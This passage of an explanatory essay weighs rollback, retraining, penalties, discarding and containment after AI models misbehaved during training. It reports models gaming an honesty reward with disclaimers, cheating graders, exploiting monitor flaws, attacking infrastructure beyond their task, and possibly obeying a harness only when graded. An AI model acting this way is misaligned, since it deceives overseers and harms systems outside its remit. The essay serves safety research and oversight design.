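| Retrain without the affected rollouts | Every affected rollout and the updates that used it | Later rollouts came from a policy that the fault had already changed |
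| Train the behaviour away | Examples of the behaviour, and separate tests for it | The model may learn when to hide the behaviour |
| Discard the model | Every copy, descendant and use of its output | One forgotten copy can stay in use |

In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. Engineers had noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even for tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding more and more disclaimers. Anthropic changed the environments that had encouraged this behaviour and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned it.

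A rollback is simple and leaves nothing from the discarded steps in the weights, so it should be the first choice when engineers notice a fault early. It works only if they correctly identify when the fault began. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every 50 steps and a faulty environment enters at step 120. Returning to step 100 removes the fault's effects. If engineers think it began at step 220 and return to step 200, the model keeps 80 steps of bad training. They also have to repair the environment before they resume, or the policy will probably learn the same behavior again.

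Reinforcement learning makes it difficult to remove only the affected rollouts and retrain. Suppose the faulty environment supplied 2% of the rollouts from step 120 onward. Engineers could delete that 2% and repeat the updates with the rest. But after the first bad update, the policy that generated the other 98% had already learned from the fault. A clean result requires new rollouts from step 120 onward, which takes about as much compute as a rollback. Reusing the recorded rollouts takes less compute, but the result is an approximation that the developer would have to test.

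It is more useful for investigating causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that outside researchers trace serious misbehaviour to particular training runs. They would search the training data for similar behaviour and, in the most thorough investigations, remove parts of the data to see how the resulting model changes. They can't do any of this if the developer kept only the final weights.

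The third option is to continue training but stop rewarding the unwanted behaviour. OpenAI is adding graders that assess how a model completed its task. It also plans to set severity thresholds for deciding whether to stop a run immediately, correct it while it continues, or make changes before the next run. Anthropic has found that environments designed to teach good conduct can substantially reduce cheating.

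When a monitor catches cheating, the trainer can either exclude the rollout or penalise it. *Steering RL training*, a comparison of such methods, found that penalties reduced cheating more than exclusion did, whatever the monitor's accuracy. A small example shows why this can happen. Suppose four of eight attempts cheat successfully, the other four fail honestly, and the monitor catches three of the cheats. If the trainer excludes those three, the remaining cheat has an advantage of 2.0, and training encourages cheating. If the trainer instead gives the three a reward of −1, the uncaught cheat still has an advantage of about 1.9, but each caught cheat has one of about −1.1. The four cheating attempts together now have a total advantage of

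1.9 − 3 × 1.1 ≈ −1.5.

Training then discourages cheating overall, as long as the caught and uncaught attempts use similar methods. If the uncaught attempt used a method that the monitor can't recognise, the penalty teaches the policy to switch to that method. *Steering RL training* reports that some models learned to exploit flaws in the monitor. Penalties from inaccurate monitors also harmed coding performance more than exclusion did. Anthropic adjusted the monitor it now runs during training so that models gain nothing by evading it.

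Correcting a model this way is reasonable for a mild habit that engineers understand, such as adding needless disclaimers. It is much riskier for a model that has learned to attack infrastructure, because a model that cheats only when cheating is rewarded could pass the final test and still have the habit.

Discarding the model avoids that uncertainty but wastes the run, and deleting the weights destroys evidence. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved in an incident. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked the company to preserve internal documents. Locking the weights away, as OpenAI did, takes the model out of use but still allows later study. The locked copies remain a target for thieves, so they need as much protection as a model in use.

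### Containment or the model's own restraint

OpenAI's experiments after the incident are the best argument for relying on the software around a model. The company built a test that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In the July evaluations, the models had run with short, general instructions. When OpenAI instead used the instructions and control software (the harness) from its products, the attack rate could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had another model review some of the July rollouts, and that model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

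The result is preliminary, and OpenAI's technical report is inconsistent about the set-up, attributing the reduction to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the harness for Codex, its coding tool, in another. Still, such a large effect from changing the harness suggests that a model's behavior depends heavily on how developers run it. A harness is also much quicker to change than a model's weights.

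Anthropic believes that isolating its evaluations from the internet as intended would have prevented its own incidents. The strongest practical reason to make infrastructure the first line of defence is that engineers can test a network barrier before a run, whereas alignment tests can miss a dangerous tendency, as Qi and colleagues' model shows.

*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI for describing better monitoring and prompts as if they reduced misalignment, when they may only suppress its symptoms. OpenAI and Anthropic both now treat the model's conduct as part of the problem. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considers the July attack as much a failure of alignment as of security, and Anthropic expects Claude to behave well when other safeguards fail.

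The hundredfold reduction may well not hold elsewhere, because models respond differently to the same kind of information. When Anthropic replayed the attack by Claude Opus 4.7 with added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model attacked much less often. Similar edits making it clearer that the target was real barely changed Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In one simulation by Qi and colleagues, the model attacked outside systems even after describing them as real, although its instructions stated that it was on the real internet and that nothing outside the evaluation was in scope. Instructions may therefore restrain another tainted checkpoint less than they restrained the one OpenAI tested.

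It is uncertain whether the result would hold for stronger models. A more capable model might find more ways around a harness, but more capable models do not always behave worse. In Anthropic's simulation of a misconfigured evaluation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

The reduction is even less certain under training pressure, because OpenAI measured it on models whose weights were not changing. If 5% of rollouts attacked the infrastructure without the harness and 0.05% did with it, a platform running 3 million rollouts a day would still have 1,500 attacks a day. If some of those attacks earned a reward, training would make the policy more likely to ignore the harness's instructions. The spread of answer copying in coding runs shows how quickly a rewarded behavior can grow. OpenAI also reports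 that checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly, unprompted, about what their grader will reward. Such a policy could learn to follow the harness only when it expects that to affect its grade.

Repairing the environments removes much of this pressure, but it doesn't determine how the model will behave elsewhere. A reader commenting on *Anthropic has some alignment problems* points out that a model that never cheats in training may have learned not to cheat at all, or only not to cheat where cheating isn't rewarded. The difference wouldn't show until the model encountered a weak grader or an open network after release.

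Inside a training cluster, a developer can rely mainly on containment, because it controls the sandbox, the network and the monitors and can stop a run that goes wrong. A released model may run in a customer's software without the developer's harness, so safety there depends more on the model's own restraint. A developer can prepare for this by testing checkpoints throughout training, with and without the harness, in a sealed simulation. If the gap between the two results widens, the weights have a growing problem that doesn't show when the harness is on, and the developer can roll back while there is still a recent clean checkpoint.
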